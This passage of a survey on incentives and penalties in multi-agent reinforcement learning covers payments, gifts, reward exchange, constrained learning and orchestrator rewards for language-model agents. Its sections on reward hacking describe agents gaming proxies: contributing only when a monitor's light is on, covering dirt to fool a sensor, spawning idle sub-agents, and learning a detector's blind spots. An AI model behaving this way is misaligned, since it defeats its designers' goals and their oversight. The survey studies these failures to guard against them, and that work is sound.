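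Yang and colleagues tested LIO in a game called the Escape Room. An agent gets 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if enough other agents pull a lever. An agent loses 1 for pulling the lever, or for making any other move while too few agents are pulling it. The best possible total is 9 with two agents, one of whom must pull the lever, and 8 with three agents, two of whom must pull it. Groups of LIO agents came close to both totals, with some agents learning to pull the lever in return for rewards from the others. Ordinary learners either stayed put or went to the closed door, and had negative totals.

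In another comparison, ordinary learners had an extra action for paying others. These agents sometimes solved the game, but their results varied greatly between runs. Reinforcement learning credits an action with rewards from the same episode, but a payment usually takes many updates to change the recipient's behaviour.

In a two-player version of Cleanup, one LIO agent learned to clean the river while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they received far more reward from the environment than ordinary learners or agents with inequity aversion, and came close to the total of a single learner that controlled both agents to maximise their combined reward. This held on a 7-by-7 map and a harder 10-by-10 map, with five runs each.

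Yang and colleagues regularly tested the apple collector's incentive network on scripted partners. For much of training, it rewarded removing waste considerably more than firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000 episodes, it also rewarded misses, probably because its real partner no longer missed and the network had forgotten the difference. A partner that was still learning could have exploited this by firing the beam without removing waste.

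### Who exploits whom

An agent can also use incentives to benefit itself at the recipient's expense. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two LIO agents learned to cooperate, with a combined reward close to −2 per round. But when Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner, the LIO agent rewarded its partner for cooperating while defecting itself, and the combined environment reward was close to −3.

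In this game, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. If only one player defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. To make its partner cooperate while it defects, the payer has to offer slightly more than 1, so that the partner ends up with slightly more than the −2 it would get from mutual defection. However, if the payments exist only in the training program, the partner actually gets −3, the worst payoff in the game.

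Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no safeguard against this use of payments. Their agents also have to accept every payment. If recipients could refuse, they might avoid being drawn into a bad deal.

### Gifts can change where learning ends

A simpler design gives agents a gift action and leaves ordinary reinforcement learning to discover its use. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, added such an action to the apple-gathering game of Perolat and colleagues. Each gift was worth 1, split among all the agents within range. The researchers compared three rules:

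- The giver loses as much as it gives.
- The giver draws on a separate budget of 40 per episode.
- The giver draws on a budget that grows by 1 for every two apples it collects.

With either gift budget, the ten agents did about as badly as those without gifts. They stripped the orchard between roughly episodes 1,500 and 3,500, then recovered by knocking one another out of play. When giving reduced the giver's own reward, the agents almost entirely avoided this collapse and reached their best results around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

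It isn't clear how the gifts achieved this. The agents that paid for their own gifts also began knocking one another out earlier, which alone reduces harvesting. All the groups ended up with about the same number of agents in play, so the gifts seem to have sped up a familiar outcome rather than created a new one.

In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues examined gifts in games that the agents play only once. A gift always lowers the giver's payoff, and the other player has no chance to respond, so no agent gives anything in equilibrium. The equilibria are therefore the same as without gifts.

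Gifts can still affect which equilibrium the agents learn. In one version of the Stag Hunt, hunting together gives each player 2, foraging gives 1 and hunting alone gives −6. A player does better by hunting only if its partner is more than 87.5 percent likely to hunt, so learners usually end up foraging. Wang and colleagues calculated the path of learning in this game from many starting points, and more of those starting points led to joint hunting when players could give gifts of 10. In experiments, deep Q-learning agents also hunted more often when they could give gifts.

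They explain this by saying that gifts reduce the risk of hunting. But in their model a gift arrives whatever the recipient does, so it raises the payoffs from hunting and foraging equally. The change must come from how the agents learn. An agent quickly learns not to give, because giving lowers its own reward, and this also shifts its probabilities of hunting and foraging. For example, an agent that mostly forages when it gives and hunts when it doesn't will hunt more often as it stops giving. Once the gifts stop, the agents remain in an equilibrium that needs no payments, as they did in the Stag Hunt after the planner was removed.

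### Why fixed incentives fail when rewards change

Learned payments usually have an upper limit, and many other methods use a fixed amount. Both can fail if the environment's rewards grow. DRIVE, a method by Altmann, Phan and colleagues, instead bases incentives on the differences between agents' rewards.

After each step, an agent that did at least as well as it expected sends its reward rᵢ to its neighbours. Each neighbour j replies with the difference Δᵢⱼ = r̄ⱼ − rᵢ, where r̄ⱼ is its own average reward in the current training period. The agents then learn from

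r̃ᵢ = rᵢ + minⱼ Δᵢⱼ − minⱼ Δⱼᵢ

The first minimum is the lowest reply agent i received, and the second is the lowest reply it gave. Each term is 0 if there was no such exchange. When an agent sends its reward and receives no requests, rᵢ cancels out, and the agent learns from the average reward of its worst-off neighbour.

Altmann and colleagues use the same Prisoner's Dilemma as above. If one player keeps defecting against a cooperator, the defector sends its reward of 0, and the cooperator, with an average of −3, replies with −3. This swaps their rewards, so the defector learns from −3 and the cooperator from 0. If both cooperate or both defect, the differences are 0 and the rewards stay the same.

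The table compares this method with MATE, an earlier one in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, here 1. It shows the reward a player learns from, first under the original payoffs and then with every payoff multiplied by ten.

| Own action, partner's action | Token of 1 | DRIVE | Token of 1, payoffs × 10 | DRIVE, payoffs × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 1 | −1 | −8 | −10 |
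| Defect, cooperate | −1 | −3 | −1 | −30 |
| Cooperate, defect | −2 | 0 | −29 | 0 |
| Defect, defect | −2 | −2 | −20 | −20 |

Under the original payoffs, a token of 1 is just enough to make cooperating better than defecting against a cooperator and equally good against a defector. When the payoffs are ten times larger, the dilemma is the same, but defecting is better against either partner, so the token would have to be worth 10. With DRIVE, cooperating is better in every case because the differences grow with the payoffs.

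Many learning programs already rescale each agent's returns to a standard range, but this doesn't solve the problem. Altmann and colleagues explain that rescaling makes ordinary learning insensitive to the size of the rewards, so ordinary agents learn to defect at any scale. Rescaling also cannot restore the balance between a large environment reward and a small token after the two are added.

DRIVE also removes the free-riding equilibrium in the five-player public goods game, at least once the agents' averages have settled. Inequity aversion could not remove this equilibrium. Before the exchange, a player who keeps its unit always earns 1 more than each contributor. When some players keep and others contribute, the exchange takes this 1 from each player who keeps and adds 1 to each contributor's reward. With four other contributors, a player learns from a reward of 2.4 if it keeps its unit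 and 3.0 if it contributes. With no other contributors, it learns from 1.0 if it keeps and 1.6 if it contributes.

### Tests against other incentives

Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in the Coin Game with two and four agents, and in an apple-gathering game with 12 agents. They trained each method 20 times, each time for 4,000 periods of ten episodes. MATE used a token of 1 throughout.

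With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE did about equally well. In both versions of the Coin Game, coins matching the collector's colour made up a larger share of those collected than with any other method. DRIVE was slightly ahead with four agents, and MATE was slightly ahead in the apple-gathering game.

The researchers then changed the rewards during training in four ways:

- Rewards rose steadily to five times their original size.
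- Rewards shrank to about 2 percent of their original size.
- Rewards started at ten times their original size and rose further in steps.
- Rewards went up and down while gradually shrinking, with a small constant added.

The first three changes hardly affected DRIVE's results. Under the fourth, cooperation dropped briefly whenever the rewards came close to zero, because there was almost no dilemma left to learn from, and then recovered. MATE withstood only the steady rise in the apple-gathering game. Everywhere else its cooperation fell considerably, sometimes below that of ordinary learners. LIO coped with every change in the four-agent Coin Game but did clearly worse in the other games.

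The settings explain part of these failures. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, LIO could give at most 3 per action. A player gains 1 by defecting under the original payoffs, so once rewards had tripled, around period 2,000 of the steady rise, even the largest incentive no longer exceeded the gain. Raising the limit might have helped. MATE's losses when rewards shrank are harder to explain, because a token of 1 was far more than needed. Altmann and colleagues suggest that incentives can also become too strong relative to the rewards.

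Inequity aversion was unlikely to produce cooperation at any scale, because the researchers used the envy weight of 5 and guilt weight of 0.05 that Hughes and colleagues had chosen for Cleanup and Harvest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs that Altmann and colleagues give for this method, guilt lowers the reward for exploiting a cooperator only from 0 to −0.15, still well above the −1 from cooperating. The guilt weight would have to exceed one third to make exploitation less rewarding than cooperation. Envy also lowers the reward for cooperating with a defector from −3 to −18. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how a well-tuned version would cope with changing rewards.

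### What the proof does not guarantee

Altmann and colleagues prove that DRIVE makes cooperation the better choice in any two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, even if every reward is multiplied by the same positive factor or has the same constant added to it. They note that the proof doesn't guarantee that learning agents will learn to cooperate.

The proof also assumes that the exploited player's average has already fallen to the payoff from being exploited. An occasional defector faces a much weaker penalty. Suppose both players cooperate for 99 rounds of a training period and one defects in the next. The partner's average falls only from −1 to −1.02, so the defector learns from −1.02 for that round. Defecting is now worse than cooperating, but only by 0.02, which a learning agent could easily miss.

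The exchange also depends on honesty. In the two-player example from Altmann and colleagues, a defector that doesn't send its reward avoids the exchange, keeps its full reward of 0 and leaves the cooperator with −3. They nevertheless argue that withholding requests brings no stable advantage, because the agent gives up the benefits of the exchange. An agent can also give false replies, which could penalise agents that have done nothing wrong. In larger groups, one honest neighbour is enough to penalise a defector, but only if the defector reports its reward.

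The guarantee also requires the change in rewards to affect all agents equally. Suppose two players cooperate, but a faulty sensor halves one player's reward from −1 to −0.5, so that player appears to be ahead. If both exchange rewards, that player learns from −1.5 and the other from 0, although neither has defected. The researchers cite worn sensors as one reason to study changing rewards, and sensors in different robots are unlikely to wear at the same rate.

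For more than two players, the proof covers only groups whose members play separate Prisoner's Dilemmas with their neighbours. The Coin Game and the apple-gathering game do not divide up this way, so the evidence for them comes from the experiments.

### Cooperation from an agent's own rewards

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, propose a rival approach in which agents exchange neither rewards nor payments. An agent estimates what its partner gains by imagining itself in the partner's place. It learns to predict the partner's response to each of its own actions, then chooses actions using

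Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, aⱼ) + α Qᵢ(s, âⱼ, aᵢ)

Here âⱼ is the predicted response. The second term uses the agent's own value estimate with the two roles reversed. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3α, and defecting is worth 4 because the partner would get 0. Cooperating is better when α exceeds one third, whether the partner cooperates or defects. The method assumes that both players have the same actions and similar interests, but their payoffs can differ in size.

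An agent that always followed this rule was easy to exploit. Against an ordinary PPO learner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it averaged 0.7 per round while its partner averaged 3.7. Morri and colleagues therefore had the agent learn a second policy that subtracts the α term, which makes it act against its partner's interests. When the partner's actions have reduced its reward too much, the agent switches to this policy for a set number of steps, then returns to cooperating.

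With this threat, the PPO learner also learned to cooperate. The pair earned 5.99 of a possible 6 per round, while two PPO learners together earned 2. In the Stag Hunt, the agent and the PPO learner earned 7.98 of a possible 8. The agent learned both policies while playing, without seeing its partner's rewards.

The threat was less useful in a small two-player version of Cleanup, where an agent can freeze its partner for several steps. The group's reward averaged 14 for two PPO learners, 16 for a PPO learner paired with the switching agent and 18 for one paired with the agent that always cooperated, although the ranges overlapped over five runs. The switching agent fired at its partner far more often, and a frozen partner cannot clean the river. The method so far works only with two players, where only one other player can be responsible for a bad result.

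## How agents exploit an added reward or penalty

Agents sometimes collect an added reward, or avoid a penalty, without helping the team. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. Earlier sections described a simulated bicycle that rode in circles, agents that punished every action and workers who timed their income to lower their taxes.

### When two rewards can disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with a proxy reward, which the agent learns from. In this case the team reward is the true reward and the shaped reward is the proxy. The two are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

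J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

where J is the expected return. Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot gets 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the rewards are hackable, because it earns more by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. If it gets 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, the rewards are unhackable as long as the robot never acts at random. They become hackable if it can choose to clean the attic with a probability of one half. Doing only that earns the robot 0.5 on average and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while cleaning only the kitchen earns it nothing but is worth 1 to the owner.

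Their main theorem generalises this. If the agent can use any policy, including those that act at random, two rewards are always hackable unless they rank every policy the same way or one of them gives every policy the same return. An agent that acts at random can trade a little of one behaviour for a little of another in any proportion. Unless both rewards value the behaviours in the same proportions, some trade raises one return and lowers the other. Limiting the agent to policies that come close to the best proxy return does not prevent this. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy exists, apart from a special case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identifies.

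The theorem covers a single agent, but it also applies to one member of a group while the others' policies stay fixed. In the five-player public goods game with a penalty of 0.5, contributing raises the player's return by 0.1 and the team's by 2. Both returns rise with the probability of contributing, so the rewards are unhackable if these are the only two actions. With a third action, they remain unhackable only if the differences in return between the three actions have the same proportions under both rewards. Difference rewards in a one-shot game and potential-based shaping of a shared team reward pass this test because they leave the differences unchanged, but a plain penalty will usually fail it.

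A plain penalty can still be useful even if it is hackable. The definition of hackability counts a reversal of any size, however unlikely the agent is to find it. It also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, which training is unlikely to discover. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022) in which agents exploited hand-made proxies in five of nine settings. They also describe runs in which both returns rose at first, but then the true return collapsed while the proxy return kept rising, so good early results don't show that a penalty is safe.

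### Four ways around a penalty

The public goods game shows how a penalty of 0.5 for keeping one's unit can fail once players have more options or information.

Players may contribute only when they know they are being monitored. Suppose a monitor checks half the rounds and a light shows when it is on. Each player contributes when the light is on and keeps its unit when the light is off, so the group total averages 10 instead of 15. A larger fine changes nothing, because no player ever incurs it. If the players couldn't see the light, any fine above 0.8 would make them contribute in every round.

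A token contribution may be enough to avoid the fine. If players can contribute any fraction of their unit and the detector accepts anything from 0.1 upwards, contributing 0.1 avoids the fine and lowers a player's payoff by only 0.04, compared with 0.4 for contributing everything. If all five players contribute 0.1, the group's total payoff is 6. The designer could instead fine players 0.5 per unit withheld, so that the fine for keeping any amount exceeds the gain.

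Players may also cause harm that the penalty doesn't cover. Suppose they can contribute a unit and then take one out of the pot before the game triples it. Taking a unit gains a player 0.4 and lowers the group total by 2, exactly as keeping one does, but the fine applies only to keeping. If all five players contribute and then take a unit back, the total is 5. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards, which the designer has to revise, from environments with loopholes, which the designer has to close. Here, either fining withdrawals or locking the pot would work. A difference reward would also deter withdrawals, without the designer having to list them.

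Finally, a large penalty can teach agents to avoid the task altogether. Suppose a player can stay out of the round, keeping its unit but getting no share of the pot and risking no fine. Early in training, players who join contribute half the time. If two of the four others contribute, joining yields an average of 2.0 before fines. A fine of 0.5 lowers this average to 1.75, which is still better than the 1 from staying out, but a fine of 3 lowers it to 0.5. The player may then stop joining before it learns that it could avoid the fine and earn 1.8 by contributing. Unlike the other three failures, this one is a mistake by the player, so introducing the fine gradually could prevent it.

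In all four cases the players pay no fines, just as they would under full cooperation, so the designer has to check the group's total reward to see the difference. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) builds this check into the design process. A language model proposes shaping terms for cooperating agents, and the program trains agents with each proposal but scores the results only on the original team reward.

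### A bonus that stopped a game

*Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (Iskander, Alonso and colleagues, 2020) describes training computer players for a video game in which two teams of three skate around an oval arena. A team must carry the ball through a series of checkpoints before it can score. Every player on the team received a reward of 2 for each point scored and 0.05 times the checkpoint's number for each checkpoint passed.

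The developers also wanted the agents to skate on the walls, so they gave the ball carrier a bonus that rose with its height on the wall, up to 0.003. An agent would need about 667 of these bonuses to match one point. Even so, the agents soon unlearned scoring and skated on the wall instead. A bonus for passing the ball also made them unlearn scoring.

Iskander and colleagues explain that the agents preferred the more immediate reward. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, receiving the full bonus at every decision is worth 0.3 in total. A reward of 2 is worth less than that if it is more than about 190 decisions away. Training episodes also ended after one goal, so scoring ended the bonuses.

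In Roller Champions, agents trained without the bonuses for passing and skating on the walls learned to do both anyway, because both helped them win. The bonuses rewarded behaviour that the original reward already encouraged. One safeguard is to cap a bonus and reduce its weight during training, as *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) does for language models rewarded for varied answers. Each bonus in Roller Champions was tiny, so a cap would have had to limit the total per episode.

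The size of the penalty a team received when its opponent earned a reward also affected how the agents played. When the penalty equalled the reward, they played cautiously and never attempted goals worth several points. When it was half the reward, they attempted such goals often and defended well. With no penalty, they quickly learned to score these goals but took longer to learn to defend.

In an early version, agents could choose impossible actions, such as passing without the ball. Training was unstable, and agents with penalties eventually did nothing. The developers fixed this by blocking those actions.

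### Penalties and throughput in a simulated factory

Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020), in *SAT-MARL*, tested whether penalties can teach agents to follow a specification. Their simulated factory is a five-by-five grid of machines. Each agent carries an item to several machines for processing and then to the exit. It gets 1 for each finished task and loses 0.1 per step. The researchers added four penalties:

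- 0.2 for using a machine, to discourage unnecessary use
- 0.1 for trying to leave the marked paths
- 0.4 for colliding with another agent
- 1.0 for acting during an emergency signal, when agents should stand still

Throughput was measured by the number of steps until every agent had finished, averaged over ten training runs. With four agents, the combined penalties clearly reduced violations without changing the number of steps. In separate tests, the path penalty didn't affect speed, while a large collision penalty slowed learning. The machine penalty increased the number of steps, and larger penalties increased it further.

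With eight agents, the combined penalties still reduced violations, but the group took longer to finish under all three learning methods tested. More agents compete for the same machines and paths, and two or three collisions cancel the reward for finishing a task.

Ritz and colleagues then trained agents with only the path penalty at first and introduced the other penalties after 2,000 and 3,000 of the 5,000 episodes. Independent Q-learners finished almost as fast as agents without penalties and committed nearly as few violations as agents trained with all the penalties from the start. The gain in speed was smaller for QMIX, a method that learns from a shared reward, and very small for value decomposition.

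Agents can finish sooner by ignoring the emergency signal. Six agents trained with every penalty from the start learned to obey the signal but failed to finish within the 50-step limit. When the researchers added the penalties halfway through training, the agents completed their tasks with few violations.

The emergency test has a theoretical problem, however. Ritz and colleagues replaced the environment's rewards with changes in a potential and, in this test only, set the final potential to zero and used no discounting. Every policy then has the same total return, as explained in the section on potential-based shaping. An agent that learned this perfectly would have no reason to work or to obey the signal, so the result depends on the agents not fully learning the final correction.

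### A cleaning robot that hides dirt

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, deliberately made the proxy reward differ from the true reward. A single robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot's reward depends on a sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, while the true reward is the number of patches the robot delivers to the bin. The robot can raise the sensor's count in a single action by covering dirt with a rug.

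Before training a robot, Osei compared two hand-written policies on 20 layouts. One covered the dirt and the other took it to the bin. Their average sensor scores were nearly the same, at 24.0 and 23.9, but their true rewards were 0 and 3.6.

The proposed remedy subtracts 2 each time the robot covers dirt and another 2 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Each removed patch adds 1 to the sensor count, so covering a patch now nets −1, delivering one still earns 1 and leaving one alone earns 0. The table shows what two trained Q-learning robots did on a fixed layout.

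| Robot | Patches covered | Patches delivered | Still carried at the end | Rise in sensor count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reward only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| With penalties | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

In each row, the rise in the sensor count equals the patches delivered plus the patches that incur a penalty. Osei proves that this always holds in this environment, so the number of penalised patches is exactly the gap between the sensor's rise and the true reward. If a designer could guarantee at most K penalised patches, the true reward would be at least the sensor's rise minus K. Osei didn't test such a limit.

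The penalties stopped the robot from covering dirt, but it may have learned to use the bin for other reasons. Half of its training data came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which the unpenalised robot didn't have, and it trained for 800 episodes instead of 500. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the true reward fell back towards that of the unpenalised robot.

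Osei is also inconsistent on two small points. Osei describes the final policy as free of abandoned dirt, although the accounts include one patch still carried at the end. Osei also reports a final sensor count of 23 for both robots, but the count starts at 20, so the first robot should have 22.

The remedy depended on knowing both exploits in advance. If the robot could also push dirt under furniture, the penalties would not cover it and the accounting would no longer be exact.

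### Setting a limit instead of a weight

Osei calls the remedy constrained reinforcement learning but keeps the penalty weight fixed at 2. In the full method, the designer sets a limit on harm and lets the training program find the weight. The agents maximise the expected reward J_R while keeping the expected cost J_C, which measures the harm, at or below a limit d. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) describes the standard approach, which combines the two in

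L = J_R − λ(J_C − d)

Here λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the penalty weight. The agents adjust their policies to raise L, and after each round of training the program updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where η sets the size of the step. The weight rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

Suppose that in the public goods game, an average of at most 0.5 players per round may keep their unit, and each player who does so receives a penalty of λ. If all five keep their units at first and η is 0.02, λ rises by 0.02 × (5 − 0.5) = 0.09 per update and reaches 0.45 after five updates. This exceeds the private gain of 0.4, so the players start to contribute. λ then falls by 0.01 per update until it drops below 0.4 and they keep their units again. If the players respond immediately to changes in λ, they keep their units in about one round in ten, which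 meets the limit on average and gives an average group total of 14.

The designer did not need to know the figure of 0.4. If every payoff were ten times larger, λ would rise to about 4 in 45 updates.

The limit has to be achievable, though. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) assumes in its analysis that some policy keeps costs strictly below every limit. A limit of 0 in the public goods game makes this impossible. If players keep their unit 5 percent of the time to explore, the average cost is 0.25 and λ grows without bound. The penalty can then become large enough to make agents avoid the task. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) notes that constrained multi-agent methods typically give up task performance for safety, and proposes more exploration as a remedy.

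### Adjustable penalties in multi-agent tests

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) tested adjustable weights in the strategy game StarCraft. The agents learned mostly in a simulator trained on real episodes. In one battle, eight agents fought eight enemies. The cost was the number of agents lost, plus any that survived if enemies remained at the end, and the limit was zero. At a weight of 1, typical variations in cost and reward had equal influence on learning. The table shows averages over three runs.

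| How the weight was set | Final weight | Cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 5 | 8.00 | 0% |
| Adjusted from the simulator's cost | 0.22 | 2.49 | 95% |
| Adjusted from the real cost | 0.54 | 2.05 | 95% |
| Faster controller using the real cost | 8.28 | 8.00 | 0% |

With a weight of 1, the team lost fewer agents and won more often, since a lost agent can no longer fight. With a weight of 5, the agents avoided combat and won nothing. The researchers had penalised survivors to discourage this avoidance, so these agents incurred the highest penalty in the table. The losses from fighting come sooner than the penalty for survivors, which may explain why the agents still learned to avoid combat.

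Adjusting the weight worked nearly as well as the best fixed value, but no method in the table met the limit of zero. The designer must also choose the step size. On a robot control task with a tight limit, the weight rose too slowly to meet the limit, while a step ten times larger met it but earned a lower reward. Across 12 StarCraft settings that allowed some losses, the method, which uses a simulator, met the limit in 5 after 100,000 steps of real play. A method without a simulator met it in 8, but after 5 million steps.

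A single weight also doesn't determine which agents should change their behaviour. *Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes two robots that meet in a narrow corridor, one carrying an urgent package. An equal penalty for collisions may make both wait, but the group would do better if the robot without the package gave way. The paper's method keeps a common multiplier but learns how much of the penalty to apply to each agent, aiming to maximise the sum of rewards.

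In one test, agents controlled the cooling of three buildings to keep them comfortable under a shared limit on excess electricity use. Two buildings were often overcooled, so cooling them less could save electricity and make them more comfortable. The method gave these two a larger share of the penalty. Average comfort reward over three runs rose from −16,870 to −14,510, while excess electricity use stayed just below the limit of 28.76 kWh. In an inventory task with 400 agents, the method raised the total reward but still exceeded one of the two limits, with a cost of 21.30 million against 20.35 million allowed.

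Cao and colleagues also tested seven agents in Melting Pot's version of Harvest. The total reward rose from 42.7 with equal shares to 50.3 with learned shares. However, the cost was only 33 to 37, and the multiplier falls whenever the cost is below its limit of 68, so there would have been little penalty left to divide. The improvement could be due to chance, since there were three training runs and the reward with equal shares had a standard deviation of 12.

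### Harm that the cost does not measure

An adjustable weight is useful only if the program measures the right harm. In the earlier example, the players contribute a unit and then take one out of the pot. If the program counts only kept units as harm, it measures zero harm, so λ falls to zero too. The program reports that the players meet the limit, even though the group earns 5 instead of 15.

If the multiplier λ is updated using the total harm but the agents' penalty still covers only kept units, no player is penalised for the remaining harm and the withdrawals continue. The cost stays above the limit, so λ rises without end. Shmueli and Shperberg construct a similar case, in which the model that predicts costs for the agents misses an unsafe action. The multiplier grows forever because the real cost is too high, but the agents never learn which action to avoid.

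In 17 of 18 runs, Shmueli and Shperberg's simulator underestimated the real cost, by about a third in the two settings they describe in detail, so they adjust the multiplier using costs from real episodes. This corrects the multiplier if the simulator underestimates all costs in the same proportion, but not if it is wrong about which actions cause them.

A designer could add a program that detects reward hacking directly. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) tested such detectors on single agents, using 2,156 expert-labelled episodes. The detectors found 81.7 percent of the hacking episodes, and 78.4 percent of the episodes they flagged were real cases. If a detector caught agents keeping their unit 81.7 percent of the time and never fined a contributor, a fine of 0.5 would still just deter keeping it, since the expected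 fine would be 0.41. But agents that train against a detector can learn which cases it misses, and the expected fine for those is zero.

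## Penalties for language-model agents that work in groups

A language model generates text in response to a prompt. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser, and letting it act on what the tools return. When these agents work in a group, a designer can penalise them in two ways that are easy to confuse.

One way to penalise a language-model agent is to subtract the penalty from its reward during training, as in the methods described so far. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what text it generates, so the effect lasts after training ends. The other way is to state in the prompt that an action loses the agent points. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the penalty matters only if the model uses that statement when it generates its answer. In the five-player public goods game, a training penalty of 0.5 for keeping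 one's unit makes that choice less likely after many rounds of trial and error. Stating the same penalty in the prompt can change the model's choice immediately or have no effect.

### Paying an orchestrator to delegate

Many groups have an orchestrator, an agent that splits up a task, creates sub-agents to do the parts and combines their results. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 84 papers, systems and benchmarks, and sorts the rewards for such groups into eight families. One family, orchestration rewards, covers decisions about running the group, such as when to create a sub-agent.

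Zhang's main example is Kimi K2.5, a model from the company Moonshot. According to the launch announcement by Kimi, it can direct up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls on one task. In the technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the developers give the orchestrator's reward as

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf measures how well the system solved the task, r_parallel rewards creating sub-agents, and r_finish rewards the share of subtasks they complete. The developers reduce the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training.

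With r_perf alone, the orchestrator can get stuck doing everything itself, which the developers call serial collapse. An orchestrator that has not yet learned to delegate well gains little from delegating, so it may stop. Rewarding it for creating sub-agents keeps it delegating, but it can earn this reward by creating many sub-agents with nothing useful to do. The developers call this spurious parallelism and added r_finish to prevent it.

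Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, each sub-agent adds 0.01, and completing all subtasks adds 0.5. An orchestrator that creates 100 idle sub-agents and gives a wrong answer earns 1, the same as one that finds the correct answer alone. If the sub-agents complete real subtasks, the two added terms total 1.5, but the orchestrator could earn the same 1.5 by giving each sub-agent a trivial subtask, such as adding two numbers. Empty delegation adds reward until both weights reach zero.

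Reducing the weights to zero restores the original reward by the end of training, without the cancelling terms of potential-based shaping. But it doesn't guarantee that the orchestrator will unlearn habits from the earlier stages. Zhang notes that Moonshot has not published its schedule and that there is no theory for choosing one. The orchestrator may go back to working alone if the weights fall too early, or learn to pad its work if they fall too late. Zhang suggests basing the schedule on a measured sign of convergence instead of the number of training steps.

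Zhang describes r_parallel as a reward for real speedup, but Moonshot's own report describes it as a reward for creating sub-agents. Idle sub-agents can earn a reward for creation but not one for speedup.

The developers encourage speed separately, by limiting the number of critical steps:

CriticalSteps = Σₜ (S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t)

The critical-step count includes, at each stage, the orchestrator's own steps and those of the slowest sub-agent. Suppose a job takes one agent 60 steps. If the orchestrator spends one step dividing it among three sub-agents that work for 20 steps each, the job takes 21 critical steps. If the sub-agents work for 50, 5 and 5 steps, it takes 51. Ten more sub-agents that waste three steps each in the same stage would not change either count, so a limit on critical steps neither encourages nor penalises creating them.

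Only the orchestrator learns during this training. The sub-agents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their answers as part of its environment. The developers chose this design partly because a wrong final answer does not show which agent made the mistake. The design also prevents the sub-agents from learning to leave the work to others.

In tests that required gathering many pieces of information, the system was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. Its F1 score, which combines accuracy and completeness, rose from 72.8 to 79.0 percent. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the two added terms contributed.

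*SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models as orchestrators, shows why the number of sub-agents is a poor measure of success. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once on average, but its speedup was no greater than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash ran a moderate number and achieved the largest speedup.

### How agents exploit each reward term

Zhang links five common failures to the rewards that encourage them.

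| What the reward pays for | How agents exploit it | Remedy in Zhang's survey |
|---|---|---|
| The team's final result | One agent does little and gets an equal share | Estimate each agent's contribution |
| Parallel work | The orchestrator creates useless sub-agents | Reward completed subtasks and count critical steps |
| Messages scored by a judge | Agents write longer messages | Reward the resolution of the debate, not its length |
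| Successful tool calls | Agents make redundant calls | Make the reward depend on the task's outcome |
| Approval by another model | The agents and the model that checks them drift together | Train the checking model against formal proofs |

The first failure is the lazy agent problem. Under a shared reward, an agent that writes only "I agree" receives as much as the agent that found the answer. One method in the survey rewards each agent according to its Shapley value, so an agent whose presence never changes the result receives nothing.

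The same difficulty applies to individual messages. A message that points out a flaw in a plan can turn a failure into a success, but a shared reward gives routine messages just as much credit. A difference reward would compare the result with what would have happened if a given message had not been sent. Among the 84 entries, Zhang found only one method that explicitly estimates this difference.

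### Paying for information and fining silence

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a task simple enough for a program to calculate the value of each message. Teams of two to four agents choose among four options, each rated −1, 0 or 1 on five attributes. The best option has the highest total, but each agent initially sees only some of the ratings.

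From the ratings an agent knows, the program calculates the probability that each option is best. It then measures how far the team is from knowing the answer by its surprisal:

Φ = −Σᵢ log₂ P(correct option, given what agent i knows)

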